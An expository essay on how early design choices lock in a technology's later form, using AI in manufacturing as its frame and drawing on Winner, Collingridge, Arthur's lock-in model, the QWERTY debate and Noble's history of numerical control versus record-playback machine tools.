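# How early design choices fix the later path of a technology: the case of AI on the factory floor

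## Why a new technology can still take several forms, and what fixes one

In manufacturing, artificial intelligence (AI) mostly means software that learns patterns from data. Firms use it to coordinate deliveries, manage purchasing, forecast machine breakdowns from sensor readings, and monitor and control processes, machines and workers on the shop floor. In *Applications and Societal Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing*, Nelson, Biddle and Shapira (2023) review the research on these uses and argue that technologies are flexible early in their development and that AI is more flexible than most. They call this plasticity, meaning the range of designs and uses still open to a technology at a given moment. In a factory, AI can extend what workers do, or it can replace, watch and micromanage them.

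Three terms describe possible effects on workers on the line. Augmentation is the use of a tool to let workers do more work, or harder work, while still using their own judgement. Deskilling is a fall in the knowledge or judgement a job requires, or in the skill its holders keep. Their skill may fall even if the job still requires judgement on paper, because they get too little practice to exercise it. Worker surveillance, which can occur alongside augmentation in the same system, is the collection of data on identifiable workers that managers can use to judge, pace or discipline them. A firm that films a bench to catch defects and files the footage by workstation and shift already has such data, whether or not any manager has looked at it.

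Plasticity means that a technology can take several forms, but it doesn't determine which one the technology will take. *Applications and societal implications of artificial intelligence in manufacturing* (2023), a short policy brief with the same title as the review, says that the outcome depends on how people design and deploy AI, who those people are and what they want from it. It calls on technologists, funders, regulators, vendors, users, workers and civil society to take part. But these groups act at different times and on different things, so a choice still open to one group may no longer be open to another.

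### Three levels of choice

Researchers make choices about the general technique when they develop methods such as image recognition. A vendor, the outside firm that designs and sells a system to the factory, makes choices about the product, including its screens, reports and price. When the system is installed, the plant chooses where the cameras hang, who sees the output and what happens next.

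A program that has learned to recognise hands and parts in video from a camera above an assembly bench can be used to warn an operator about a missing screw or to time the operator's movements to the second. The technique does not determine what the finished system should do. The vendor largely determines this by deciding what the software counts, whether the screen faces the operator or the supervisor, and how long the video is kept. The plant determines the rest, for example by letting the operator overrule an alert or by using the alerts in disciplinary hearings.

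General-purpose learning software stays open at these last two levels because the equipment does little to determine its purpose. A stamping die makes one part, and a firm that wants another part needs another die. The behaviour of learning software depends on its training data, the target its developers set and where its output goes. A vendor can change all three without inventing a new method and often without changing the camera, though collecting and labelling new examples costs money.

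The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), separated the decision whether to adopt a technology from later decisions about its features, such as the components, programs and modes of access of a computer system. His longest example is a tomato harvester developed by researchers at the University of California. It cut costs by roughly five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large growers. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Engineers later added electronic sorters to the basic machine, which shifted wealth and power in the industry again.

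However, a technology can be flexible even when a product built on it is not. Suppose a plant buys a closed product that only ranks operators by speed. Image recognition can still be developed in many other ways, but the plant can only use the ranking or switch it off. A researcher who calls AI flexible and a plant manager who reports having no choice may therefore both be right.

### How openness ends

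Much public talk about AI leaves no room for choice at any level. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* contrasts the politicians and computer scientists who present AI as a force out of control with the prevailing view among scholars, that society shapes technology. Pinch and Bijker (1984) gave an influential statement of the scholarly view in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. They borrowed a rule from the sociology of science that accepted and rejected beliefs must be explained by the same kinds of cause. Applied to machines, the rule means that a historian may not explain a design's success by saying that it worked, because people had to come to agree on what counted as working.

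Pinch and Bijker used the term "interpretative flexibility" (later usually "interpretive flexibility") to describe how different groups can see different meanings and problems in the same object. Their main technical example was the bicycle. For the high-wheeled "Ordinary" of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists the producers, the athletic young men who rode it, women cyclists and opponents of cycling. A young man might value the height that made the machine dangerous to everyone else.

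The argument over a design ends in what Pinch and Bijker called closure. According to *The Social Construction of Technology*, they held that designers stop when the relevant groups accept that the design works for them. Sometimes closure is rhetorical, and declaring the problem solved is enough. Sometimes the problem changes. The air tyre was first meant to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists did not much mind, but they accepted it once it proved faster on the track. By Rosen's count in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the safety bicycle took nineteen years to get its low wheels, rear chain drive, diamond frame and air tyres.

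An account based on agreement between groups fits a consumer market better than a factory, because an operator who dislikes a camera usually cannot refuse it the way a cyclist can decline to buy a bicycle. Winner emphasized this inequality of power, using the example of a foundry. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his reaper works in Chicago while he was fighting the iron moulders' union. Run by unskilled men, the machines made worse castings at a higher cost. McCormick abandoned them after three years, but by then the union had gone, so the main effect of his technical choice remained after he had completely reversed it.

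Winner concluded that people have by far the most latitude when they first introduce a technique. He argued that equipment, investment and habit then fix the choice, and the original flexibility vanishes "for all practical purposes". That last claim is too strong, as an example in his own essay shows. During the 1970s, disabled people in the United States organised against buses, buildings and pavements that shut them out. Their political movement led to the redesign of a whole range of these, reversing some long-established choices at considerable expense.

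An opposing argument is that some technologies could never have taken a different form. Winner discussed Friedrich Engels, who argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships impose authority on workers under any social system, because somebody must coordinate the timing. Winner distinguished a strong version of this thesis, that a technology requires a certain political arrangement, from a weaker one, that it is only highly compatible with that arrangement. He accepted the strong version for the atom bomb. For large industrial systems, he found ample evidence that central managerial control suits them but left open whether they need it. In a factory, an AI camera system's usefulness for surveillance is evidence of compatibility. To support the strong version, one would also have to show that the system fails when managers cannot see individual records.

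Even if latitude is greatest at the start, choosing well then is hard, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still easily change the technology, but by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. His own formulation, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reassesses the dilemma for current debates about responsibility and accountability in innovation.

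Collingridge's argument applies more strongly to some harms than to others. Anyone can see on the day of installation that a system stores named records of each worker's pace. Deskilling is much closer to what he had in mind, because people lose skills over years and a firm may discover the loss only when the software fails and nobody remembers how to do the job without it.

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "momentum" for what happens on the side of the dilemma where change has become difficult. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) treats technology as a set of sociotechnical systems, in which machines, firms, laws and people form one working whole. These systems gain momentum as they grow. According to *Momentum*, once the builders of a system have made and carried out the basic decisions, it tends to continue in the same direction. Hughes had drawn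 the idea from some fifty years of electric power history. In a passage quoted in *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he listed businesses, government agencies, professional societies and schools among the bodies that add to momentum. The metaphor alone doesn't distinguish a system that is hard to redirect from one that nobody has tried to redirect. To tell them apart, it helps to identify what specifically keeps a system on its course.

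### What holds a choice in place

Money already spent is the most familiar explanation for why a technology stays in one form, though a rational firm ignores the price it paid for its old system. But if that system still runs, the firm compares the full cost of a replacement with only the running cost of what it has, so the replacement has to be much better to justify switching.

Training works in a similar way, except that the investment is in people. Operators, maintenance staff and supervisors learn one system's menus and quirks, and colleges begin to teach it. Standards tie one purchase to others, because a new machine has to exchange data with the machines and planning software around it. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge becomes more valuable to each railway as more connecting lines adopt it.

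With learning software, accumulated data also helps fix the form a technology takes. A plant that has logged the duration of every task for five years has excellent data for a system that predicts and enforces durations, but almost none for a system that helps operators diagnose faults, because nobody recorded what the experienced operators noticed or why they stepped in. An early decision about what to record therefore limits which later products will work well, and the plant cannot recover the missing years of data by spending more money.

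Finally, some people gain from the established arrangement and will defend it. A vendor earns licence fees, and a manager gets reports that make the job easier. Workers can defend it too, if their grades and pay depend on a skill it requires.

### A model of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that a choice can become fixed even when nobody defends it and everybody chooses sensibly. His model, set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), became famous through the version published in 1989. It depends on increasing returns to adoption, which means that the more people have chosen an option, the more attractive it becomes to the next adopter. The usual reason is learning by using, in which experience with a technology leads to better versions of it.

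Suppose that plants arrive one after another and each buys one of two competing systems, A or B. Half the plants are of type R and naturally prefer A, while the rest are of type S and naturally prefer B. They arrive in random order, so each newcomer is equally likely to be of either type. The payoffs below use illustrative numbers, and nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters of each system.

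| Type of plant | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10 + 0.5nA | 8 + 0.5nB |
| S | 8 + 0.5nA | 10 + 0.5nB |

At first, each type chooses the system it naturally prefers. If A has eight adopters and B has four, a new type S plant gets 12 from either system and is indifferent. If A has nine and B has four, the same plant gets 12.5 from A and 12 from B, so it chooses A despite its natural preference for B. In general, a type S plant prefers A once 8 + 0.5nA exceeds 10 + 0.5nB, which happens when A leads by at least five adopters. From then on, both types choose A, each purchase lengthens the lead, and B never sells again. By symmetry, a lead of five for B ends sales of A.

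Until that point the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. Write E(d) for the average number of further adopters before lock-in when the lead is d. One adopter arrives, and the lead becomes d + 1 or d − 1 with equal chance, so

E(d) = 1 + ½E(d + 1) + ½E(d − 1),

with E equal to zero at a lead of five in either direction. The solution is E(d) = 25 − d², and a market that starts level therefore takes 25 adopters on average. (This assumes that a plant facing an exact tie keeps its natural preference. If it tosses a coin, the average falls to about 20.) The typical wait is shorter than the average suggests, because a few long contests pull the average up: half of all sequences lock in by the nineteenth adopter.

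Which system wins depends on the order in which buyers arrive. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats sales as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, the points from which the walk never returns. The standard result for such walks is that A, with a lead of d sales, wins with probability (d + 5)/10. A's chance is therefore 50 per cent from a level start, 60 per cent with a lead of one, and 80 per cent with a lead of three. The two types of buyer are equally numerous and their tastes exactly mirror each other, so an observer could not predict the winner from costs or preferences. This is called path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of earlier choices and not only on which option is better.

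So far neither system is better overall, but a worse system can also win. Suppose every plant is of type R and B improves faster with use, by 0.6 per adopter instead of 0.5. The first plant would get 10 from A and 8 from B, so it chooses A. Every later plant also does best by choosing A. A plant with thirty predecessors gets 25 from A. It would get 26 from B if those thirty had chosen B, but as the first to try B it would get only 8. This is lock-in, the state in which any single adopter would lose more than it gained by leaving the established option.

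Timing matters for policy too. In the two-type example, when A is just five ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 would persuade the next type S plant to buy B. When A is twenty-five ahead, the subsidy must exceed 10.5. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies become ineffective after lock-in, and that a large enough subsidy risks tipping the market to the other technology instead of balancing the two.

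The model applies to factories only where technologies have increasing returns, and Arthur was clear that many do not. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared their market until the 1920s because each suited different grades of cotton. Two options can coexist where learning levels off. The model also excludes vendors who cut prices to win early customers, buyers who wait, and updates that improve a system after its purchase, all of which matter in a real software market.

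Another limit of the model is that it counts only payoffs to the plant, which is the adopter. Effects on the people who work with the system count only if they change the plant's payoff, through their output or resistance. A market could therefore settle on the option that is best for every buyer and still leave workers with less skill and more surveillance than the alternative would have.

### The keyboard dispute

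The QWERTY keyboard, still on most desks, is the standard historical example of lock-in. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The machine's metal typebars clashed and jammed, so he rearranged its originally alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce the clashes. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals without typebars soon appeared. Some offered an "Ideal" keyboard with DHIATENSOR in the home row, ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

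Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it disappeared. David's explanation begins with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was adapted from the start to Remington's layout. A typewriter was now worth more to an office if trained typists knew its keyboard, and a typist's training was worth more if many offices had the matching machine. Whichever layout was ahead became cheaper to use. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, while typists had to relearn a habit. This difference was decisive, because it led manufacturers to adapt the machines to the typists. Employers also had little reason to pay for retraining, since a retrained typist could take the new skill to another firm.

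David called the result standardisation on "the wrong system". His evidence was the performance of a rival keyboard layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. Its devotees held most typing speed records, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s indicated that retraining typists would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found it weak. Dvorak was himself serving in the Navy as an expert on time-and-motion studies, and the Navy's report did not treat its comparison groups alike. A 1956 study for the US General Services Administration gave a different result. Typists needed well over twenty-five days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout, and after that they improved less than QWERTY typists who received extra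 practice.

Liebowitz and Margolis made a larger objection in a 1995 article, which does not depend on typewriters. They distinguished three kinds of path dependence that people often confuse. In the first, history leads to one of several equally good outcomes, which harms nobody. In the second, it leads to an outcome that people regret in hindsight, although they chose reasonably given what they knew. In the third, it leads to a bad outcome even though people knew enough at the time to avoid it and doing so would have been worthwhile. They argued that only the third kind is a market failure and that convincing examples are rare, because somebody can usually make money by promoting a better design, for instance by lending machines or subsidising training.

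On the keyboard itself, they have the stronger argument, because the tests used to show that QWERTY is much worse than Dvorak's layout are too weak to support that claim. David had been more careful about the general point than his readers often were. He wrote that the story was illustrative and did not establish how much of the world works this way. In later essays he replied that path dependence describes a kind of process and does not imply that the outcome is efficient or inefficient, so a lack of proven mistakes does not refute it.

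For factories, a more important reply is that the test of avoidability depends on what people knew when they chose, and Collingridge's point was that they usually don't know the harms at that stage. Liebowitz and Margolis would therefore regard nearly every serious regret as nobody's failure. That may be a fair verdict on the people who chose, but it is no reason to ignore the harm or to make the next choice equally hard to correct. The argument that somebody will profit from the better design also assumes that whoever benefits can pay for it, but an operator who would keep more skill under another system is not the vendor's customer.

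The objection still leaves a burden of proof on anyone who claims that another design would have been better. The fact that one design prevailed does not show that another would have served anyone better, and it is easy to invent a kinder technology that nobody ever got to work. Each case on the factory floor therefore has to be checked for a workable alternative, preferably one that somebody built and ran. If there was one, it matters who chose between the options, at which of the three levels, and whether the people who would work with the result had any part in the decision. It also matters whether anyone could later reverse the choice, what that would have cost, and whether a reversal would have restored the skills and bargaining power lost in the meantime.

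## Numerically controlled machine tools: who would program the machine

The automation of machine tools after the Second World War is a useful first case because engineers built and demonstrated the alternative. A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal from a workpiece to shape a part. Machinists ran these tools with cranks, levers and handles, and judged the cut by touch, sound and sight. Most of the machines produced small batches of many different parts, so an automatic version needed instructions that could be changed for each part.

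In *Social choice in machine design* (1979), the historian David Noble divided the engineering problem into building controls that could read a tape and turn its signals into motion, and putting the right information on the tape. Wartime work on gunfire control had largely solved the problem of motion. Preparing the tape was a new problem, and engineers found two quite different ways to solve it.

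### Two ways to make a tape

Record-playback automated a machine tool by recording a machinist's movements and repeating them. Noble's longer account, *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued in 2011), describes the version that General Electric (GE) built in Schenectady, New York. To make the recording for each different part, the machinist read the blueprint and cut the first one by hand, or guided a stylus along a template if the shape was a difficult curve. Small electrical generators on the machine converted each movement into a shift in the timing of a signal, and a recorder stored the signals on magnetic tape. To make another copy, an operator played the tape back, and motors drove the machine along the same path to within a thousandth of an inch.

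Numerical control (NC) did not need a first cut. A programmer in an office described the part mathematically, worked out the path the cutting tool should follow, and broke that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. The machine's controls read the code from a tape and turned it into motion. Somebody then had to run the program on the machine to find the programmer's mistakes, and the tape had to be corrected and run again.

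An example shows how much calculation this took. Suppose the cutter has to follow a quarter circle with a radius of ten inches, but the machine can move only in straight lines. A straight cut of length L deviates from a circle of radius R by about L²/(8R) at its midpoint. To stay within a thousandth of an inch, each cut can be no longer than about 0.28 inches, so the quarter circle takes 56 cuts. The programmer has to calculate the coordinates of every end point and shift them to allow for the width of the cutter. A wing panel takes many such passes. A machinist with a stylus and a template could trace the arc in one sweep without any calculation.

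Noble compared NC with the Jacquard loom of 1804, whose punched cards came from a pattern on graph paper, and record-playback with the player piano, whose later versions captured a pianist's touch. (Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at GE, took the record-playback lathe as the inspiration for his novel *Player Piano*.)

GE's engineers promoted record-playback as a way to multiply the work of a few outstanding machinists, so that a plant could hire lower-paid operators for the rest. It was not meant to protect machinists, but each new part still needed a skilled person at the machine, and small-batch shops get new parts all the time.

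### The trials of record-playback

Two young GE engineers, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, demonstrated their system in 1947. A year earlier, machinists had led the biggest strike in the company's history, in which fifteen thousand workers walked out in Schenectady alone. The engineers cut all the demonstration parts themselves and did not tell the union about the project.

The machine builders who came to watch found many faults with it. Any error in a template went onto the tape. The motors added a small error during recording and another during playback, and aircraft firms wanted far greater accuracy. The controls contained about two hundred electronic tubes, which seemed too complex for a shop floor. GE's engineers had answers to several of these complaints but had not built them. For example, they could not yet play a tape faster than they had recorded it, and Holmes later said the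 money ran out first. His superior, Harry Palmer, thought machine tool users would have wanted the system. But GE sold its controls only to the companies that built the machines, so the users never knew about it.

Other inventors developed similar systems, with similar results. Eric Leaver demonstrated a recording system on a lathe in Canada in 1947. At the Gisholt company in Wisconsin, Hans Trechsel designed one for machinists to use on the shop floor, but Noble reports that Gisholt shelved it after Giddings and Lewis, a leading maker of NC machines, bought the company. The best evidence that recording worked in ordinary production comes from Britain. Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, found six record-playback machines in use there in 1968, all jig borers, which drill holes in precise positions. The machinists who ran them had kept control of the work and their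 old pay scale. These machines show that the alternative was workable, but six are too few to show that it would have been profitable across an industry.

Thomas Edwards, an experienced metalworking engineer on the Air Force's staff, advocated recording. He monitored the NC research that the Air Force was funding at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1951 he argued that digital commands suited jobs that needed a hundred or fewer commands a minute, while the MIT milling machine needed 15,000. He said that recording a first cut would cost less and require no high-speed computer. William Pease, who directed the MIT project, answered that nobody had yet studied tape preparation properly. Edwards helped Giddings and Lewis win a contract for a record-playback mill to cut aircraft skins at Lockheed, but the builders switched to tapes that a computer prepared in an office before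 regular production began. Edwards eventually left the Air Force in frustration.

### Air Force money and the APT language

The idea for NC came from John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan. He was using a computer to calculate where to drill holes along the curved edge of a template, and he realised that the computer could also position the drill. He sold the idea to the Air Force in 1949 and passed most of the research to MIT, which demonstrated a working milling machine three years later.

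By Noble's count, the military spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading NC between 1949 and 1959. Until 1953, Giddings and Lewis was the only company interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955 the Air Force changed its specification for stockpiled machine tools from machines that followed templates to NC machines. It committed to paying for the purchase, installation and maintenance of more than a hundred of them in its contractors' factories, when the only complete NC machine was in the MIT laboratory. In Arthur's model, a subsidy has the most effect when it comes early, as this one did. Machine builders increased their research and development spending eightfold between 1951 and 1957, and they designed for a customer that cared much more about performance than price.

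Programming remained the main obstacle. Graduate students at MIT wrote the first programs by hand, and later programs used a separate computer routine for each kind of surface. In 1956 Douglas Ross, a young engineer and mathematician, proposed a general system called APT, for Automatically Programmed Tools. It supplied a skeleton program for moving a cutter through space, which the programmer filled in for each part. A postprocessor program then adapted the result to a particular make of machine. The Air Force liked APT because contractors could exchange programs and change designs quickly in a war, and it pressed the industry to adopt APT as the standard.

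Many aircraft plants already had their own programming languages, which were less flexible than APT but proven and fairly simple to use. Senior managers overruled their staff's objections to APT because they wanted Air Force contracts. APT also needed a large computer and programmers with mathematical training, so firms that could afford neither lost access to government work. Noble judged that the standard held back simpler languages for a decade. Whether or not anyone intended it, APT also moved the programming of complex shapes further from the shop floor, because a machinist could not write and process an APT program at the bench.

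### Control, cost and five axes

Noble argues that NC won because managers wanted to control production, and that cost alone cannot explain their choice. Earl Troup, who worked at GE, recalled that NC put the machine in the hands of management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" A visitor to the GE demonstrations had made the same point: "Do what I say, not what I do." Machinists who set the speed of their machines could limit output, a practice called pacing. They might do so to make work last when they feared layoffs, or to keep managers from seeing a faster speed and cutting the rate per piece. John Dutcher, a GE engineer, remembered Bethlehem Steel complaining that its operators finished perhaps eight steel rolls a day no matter what. He designed an automatic grinding machine to take that decision away from them, and said that record-playback could not have done it.

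These are unusually frank statements from people who built and sold the equipment. However, Noble collected many of them decades after the events, and the relevant Air Force records had been destroyed before he began. He also wrote the book openly as a contribution to the labour movement. The recollections show that managers welcomed more control, but not that they would have bought record-playback if control had not been an issue.

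Control and cost are also hard to separate. A manager who wants twelve rolls a day instead of eight wants both. Noble replied that a machine can raise profits by making an hour's work more productive or by breaking workers' resistance, and that the difference can't be seen in accounts that show only the profit. He is right, but this doesn't show which motive decided a purchase. A case where managers gave up savings to keep control would be better evidence, and Noble describes one that comes close. A company let a group of NC machinists work without foremen or a punch clock, schedule their own parts and get some training in programming. Morale improved, and scrap, absenteeism and turnover fell. After a few years the company ended the experiment, saying that the bonus it paid participants would be too expensive to extend to more workers. A union official who had supported the experiment said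 the company was losing control of the workforce.

The rival explanation is based on the aircraft parts the Air Force wanted. Making them required a machine to move along four or five axes at once, three for position and the rest for the angle between the tool and the work. A machinist turning handles could not coordinate them all, so there was no skilled performance to record. Noble conceded that these parts were beyond both manual methods and record-playback, but he added in the later book that more than 90 per cent of metalworking jobs were within a machinist's ability. Both points can be true, because the aircraft firms and the small machine shops needed different things.

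Programs were also easier to change when a design changed. If an engineer moved a hole by half an inch, a programmer could alter a few numbers, while a record-playback shop had to cut the part again or splice a new section into the tape. A recording also preserved the conditions of the original cut, including the small adjustments the machinist made without thinking as the tool wore down. Those adjustments would be wrong on playback with a fresh cutter, though Peaslee considered it a strength that the tape captured them. In the early 1950s, preparing NC tapes was slow and costly, which offset much of the advantage of programs, but cheaper computing later removed that handicap.

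The history of robots also counts against a simple version of the control argument. Noble noted that recording a worker's movements long remained the main way to program industrial robots, so managers did not object in general to machines that copied workers. They may still have objected in machining, where skilled workers had more power over output.

Air Force requirements are enough to explain why NC was worth developing, but not why recording disappeared for simpler parts. GE's tape controls could still record after the company dropped the feature from the manuals, so offering both methods cannot have been very expensive. Managers' wish for control, the appeal of selling to subsidised customers and GE's distance from small shops all worked against recording, but Noble's evidence is not enough to separate their effects.

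Historians disagreed about the book along similar lines. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, reports that most academic reviews were positive, but that the labour historian David Brody called Noble's approach dogmatic and saw a gap between what the military wanted and what corporations wanted. Merritt Roe Smith admired the book but objected that Noble had disregarded economic explanations. Smith also wrote that there was no comparable scholarship to compare it with, which the obituary describes as still true in 2011. The standard account of this case therefore depends heavily on one historian's research.

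### What happened to machinists' skill

Noble's question about control belongs to a wider argument about deskilling. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces this argument to Harry Braverman, who revived Karl Marx's analysis of work in the 1970s. Braverman argued that managers under capitalism separate conception from execution by taking over the planning and leaving workers with narrow, repetitive steps, which require less training and lower wages. NC looks like a clear example, with conception in the programming office and execution at the machine. Braverman's critics said that he romanticised craft work and treated workers as passive.

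Noble shared part of that criticism. He thought Braverman had tended to infer what happened on the shop floor from what managers intended. Many firms tried putting unskilled people on NC machines. But cutters wore down, castings varied and programs contained errors, and somebody had to notice these problems before the machine ruined an expensive part. The firms soon raised the job's grade, or kept the low grade officially but gave the job to their most skilled workers for extra pay.

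Operators also continued to set the pace of work. The machines had a dial that let them slow the cut, and in some shops they kept every dial at 70 or 80 per cent. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 per cent of the intended speed, so that a dial set at 70 per cent would still give 91 per cent. Others locked the dials and then had trouble producing good parts.

A machine may need a skilled operator yet give that person little chance to use the skill. In case studies published in 1984, the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that NC machines at the firms it visited were less challenging to operate than conventional ones. This finding supports Braverman more than Noble's stories of indispensable operators do, but the studies covered only a few selected firms, so they don't establish how common the problem was.

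Keefe (1991), in *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, tested the claim on a larger scale. He used industry wage surveys to track skill levels in 57 machining jobs in the US non-electrical machinery industry during thirty years in which NC spread. Depending on the measure, average skill either fell by 1 per cent or did not change significantly. This is equally strong evidence against a general collapse in machining skill and against the view that the new machines generally raised it.

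NC may still have affected some workers despite Keefe's result, because an average can stay level while some workers gain and others lose. Official job categories may also lag behind the work, as they did where firms kept skilled NC operators in a low grade. And a study of machining jobs may miss planning work that has moved to an office.

A smaller study suggests who might have lost out. In *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining*, Martin and Beach (1992) compared 30 machinists, 8 machine operators and 7 engineers on paper-and-pencil tasks based on the phases of machining. (CNC, or computer numerical control, is NC with a computer built into the machine.) People who had started their careers by learning on the job were less likely to do programming, and younger workers used CNC machines more often. With 45 participants, these results are only suggestive, but they are consistent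 with programming, the new part of the skill, going to people with different training.

### The same machines in different plants

Maryellen Kelley's *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) examines who programmed the machines, using a 1986–87 national survey of production managers at a size-stratified random sample of plants in 21 industries. Kelley estimated how the chance that blue-collar workers had programming duties varied with the technology, the product market, the plant's job structure, its labour relations and the kind of organisation it belonged to. Technology and product market alone did not determine whether workers had these duties. Small plants in small firms tended to offer workers the greatest opportunities to program, even after allowing for technical and economic conditions.

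This complicates Noble's account, which he based largely on aircraft contractors and big companies such as GE. After James Fallows reviewed *Forces of Production* in the *New York Review of Books*, B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, replied in a letter that aerospace accounted for fewer than 10 per cent of installed NC machines. He agreed that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting, but said that the typical user was a small job shop, where the effect was the opposite of deskilling. Kuttner had a business interest in saying so, but Kelley's survey also suggests this pattern. Small shops were late to get NC, partly because of APT, and then often gave more of the programming to their machinists than large firms did.

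Large plants did not all follow Braverman's model either. Kelley (1989), in *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, concluded that office and shop-floor workers in US plants shared control of the machines, so neither strict separation nor worker control described these plants well. In a further analysis, Kelley found that plants used programmable machines most efficiently where production workers did more of the programming and each worker looked after more machines. Unionised plants were also more efficient than non-union ones. If letting workers program caused the better results, managers who refused it were giving up output to keep control, as Noble suspected. But the cause could also run the other way, because plants with more capable workers may be more willing to trust them with programming.

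Firms in different countries also divided the work differently. In a thesis on the use of NC, Chiles (1986) noted that German companies used higher-level skills on the shop floor more than British companies did.

Noble's best comparison is between GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which he visited in 1978. The two had similar numbers of employees, made similar aircraft parts and turbines, and used the same types of CNC machine. The built-in computer let an operator edit a program at the machine. At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers were allowed to do this, and managers often locked the controls. If a program failed on the night shift, when no programmer was around, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning.

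At Kongsberg, all operators had training in NC programming. They changed the order of operations, added or removed steps, and sometimes restructured a whole program. Once satisfied, an operator pressed a button to produce a corrected tape, which went into the plant's library after a programmer approved it. Specialists still wrote most of the APT programs for complex aircraft parts. One of them told Noble that "the operator knows best", because the operator had to make the part.

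The Norwegian arrangement grew out of union strength as well as goodwill. In 1971 the Iron and Metalworkers' Union hired the Norwegian Computing Center to study the new systems. The Kongsberg local later had a "data shop steward", a former assembly worker who checked each proposed system for features that could measure individuals or restrict their freedom at work. Noble called the plant unusual even for Norway, and two factories in different countries differ in far more than their programming rules. Still, the comparison shows that the machine did not require the arrangement at Lynn.

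*When should workers embrace or resist new technology?* (Edwards and Ramirez, 2016) distinguishes effects inscribed in a technology from those that arise as people use it. A machine gun built for a crew of three favours teams of three, but it implies much less strongly that one member should command the other two. Similarly, NC requires somebody to write a program before the machine can cut, but that person need not work in an office. The choice of NC over recording still mattered because it made programming a separate task that managers could assign to someone other than the machinist. Whether they did so depended on the firm's size, its workers' training and the union's strength.

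Abandoning record-playback was also harder to reverse than keeping operators from editing programs. Engineers at MIT and Ford later tried to revive record-playback for machine tools with newer computers, but Noble reports that they failed. A plant like Lynn could have trained its operators to edit programs and unlocked the controls.

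## Machine tools designed for skilled operators

Unlocking the controls at a plant like Lynn would have given machinists a programming method that engineers had designed for offices. From the mid-1970s, some engineers tried to design a method around what machinists already knew. Two of the main advocates of this approach, Howard Rosenbrock and Mike Cooley, worked in Britain. Rosenbrock was a leading control theorist at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology (UMIST). Cooley was an Irish-born engineer and union leader. He took part in workplace activism at Lucas Aerospace in the late 1970s and won the Right Livelihood Award in 1981 for his work on "human-centred" production (Lowry, 2020).

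Rosenbrock saw two ways to bring computers into skilled work, as Cooley (1987) explains in *Human Centred Systems*. One is to accept what the worker knows and supply better tools for using it. The other is to break the work into a sequence of simple choices, so that someone with less training can do it. Rosenbrock demonstrated the first with software for engineers who design automatic control systems. The computer's displays let the engineer judge a system's stability, speed of response and sensitivity to disturbances. If the result was poor, the displays showed how to improve it, but the engineer decided what to change.

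Cooley feared that the second way was becoming dominant, even in professional work. His example was HARNESS, a program architects used to arrange predetermined building elements on a screen. Architects at a British Computer Society meeting said that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design jobs, because employers thought they had lost their skills. This is hearsay about a few people, but it describes a kind of deskilling that a survey of job grades would miss.

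### Programming a part at the lathe

In conventional NC programming, someone describes the part's points, lines and surfaces in coded commands. Cooley proposed "part programming by doing", based on doctoral research that David Gossard completed at MIT in 1975. The machinist would watch a moving picture of the workpiece, clamps and cutting tool, and turn a crank or move a joystick to cut the part on the screen. The computer would convert these movements into a program. This was close to record-playback, except that the machinist would make the first cut without the sound and feel of cutting metal.

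Large companies and funding bodies showed little enthusiasm, which Cooley put down to an "entirely political judgement", though he gave no cost comparison. In the mid-1970s, a moving display of the whole working area would have needed a lot of computing power for a single lathe, so cost is at least as plausible an explanation.

Rosenbrock's lathe project began at UMIST in the early 1980s with money from the British research councils. He described its goal as a manufacturing system whose operators were "not subordinate to machines". The team designed control software that let the operator program parts at the lathe instead of waiting for a tape from the office. *Designing Human-centred Technology* (1989), the book Rosenbrock edited about the project, presents this as a choice between tools that support skill and machines that replace it.

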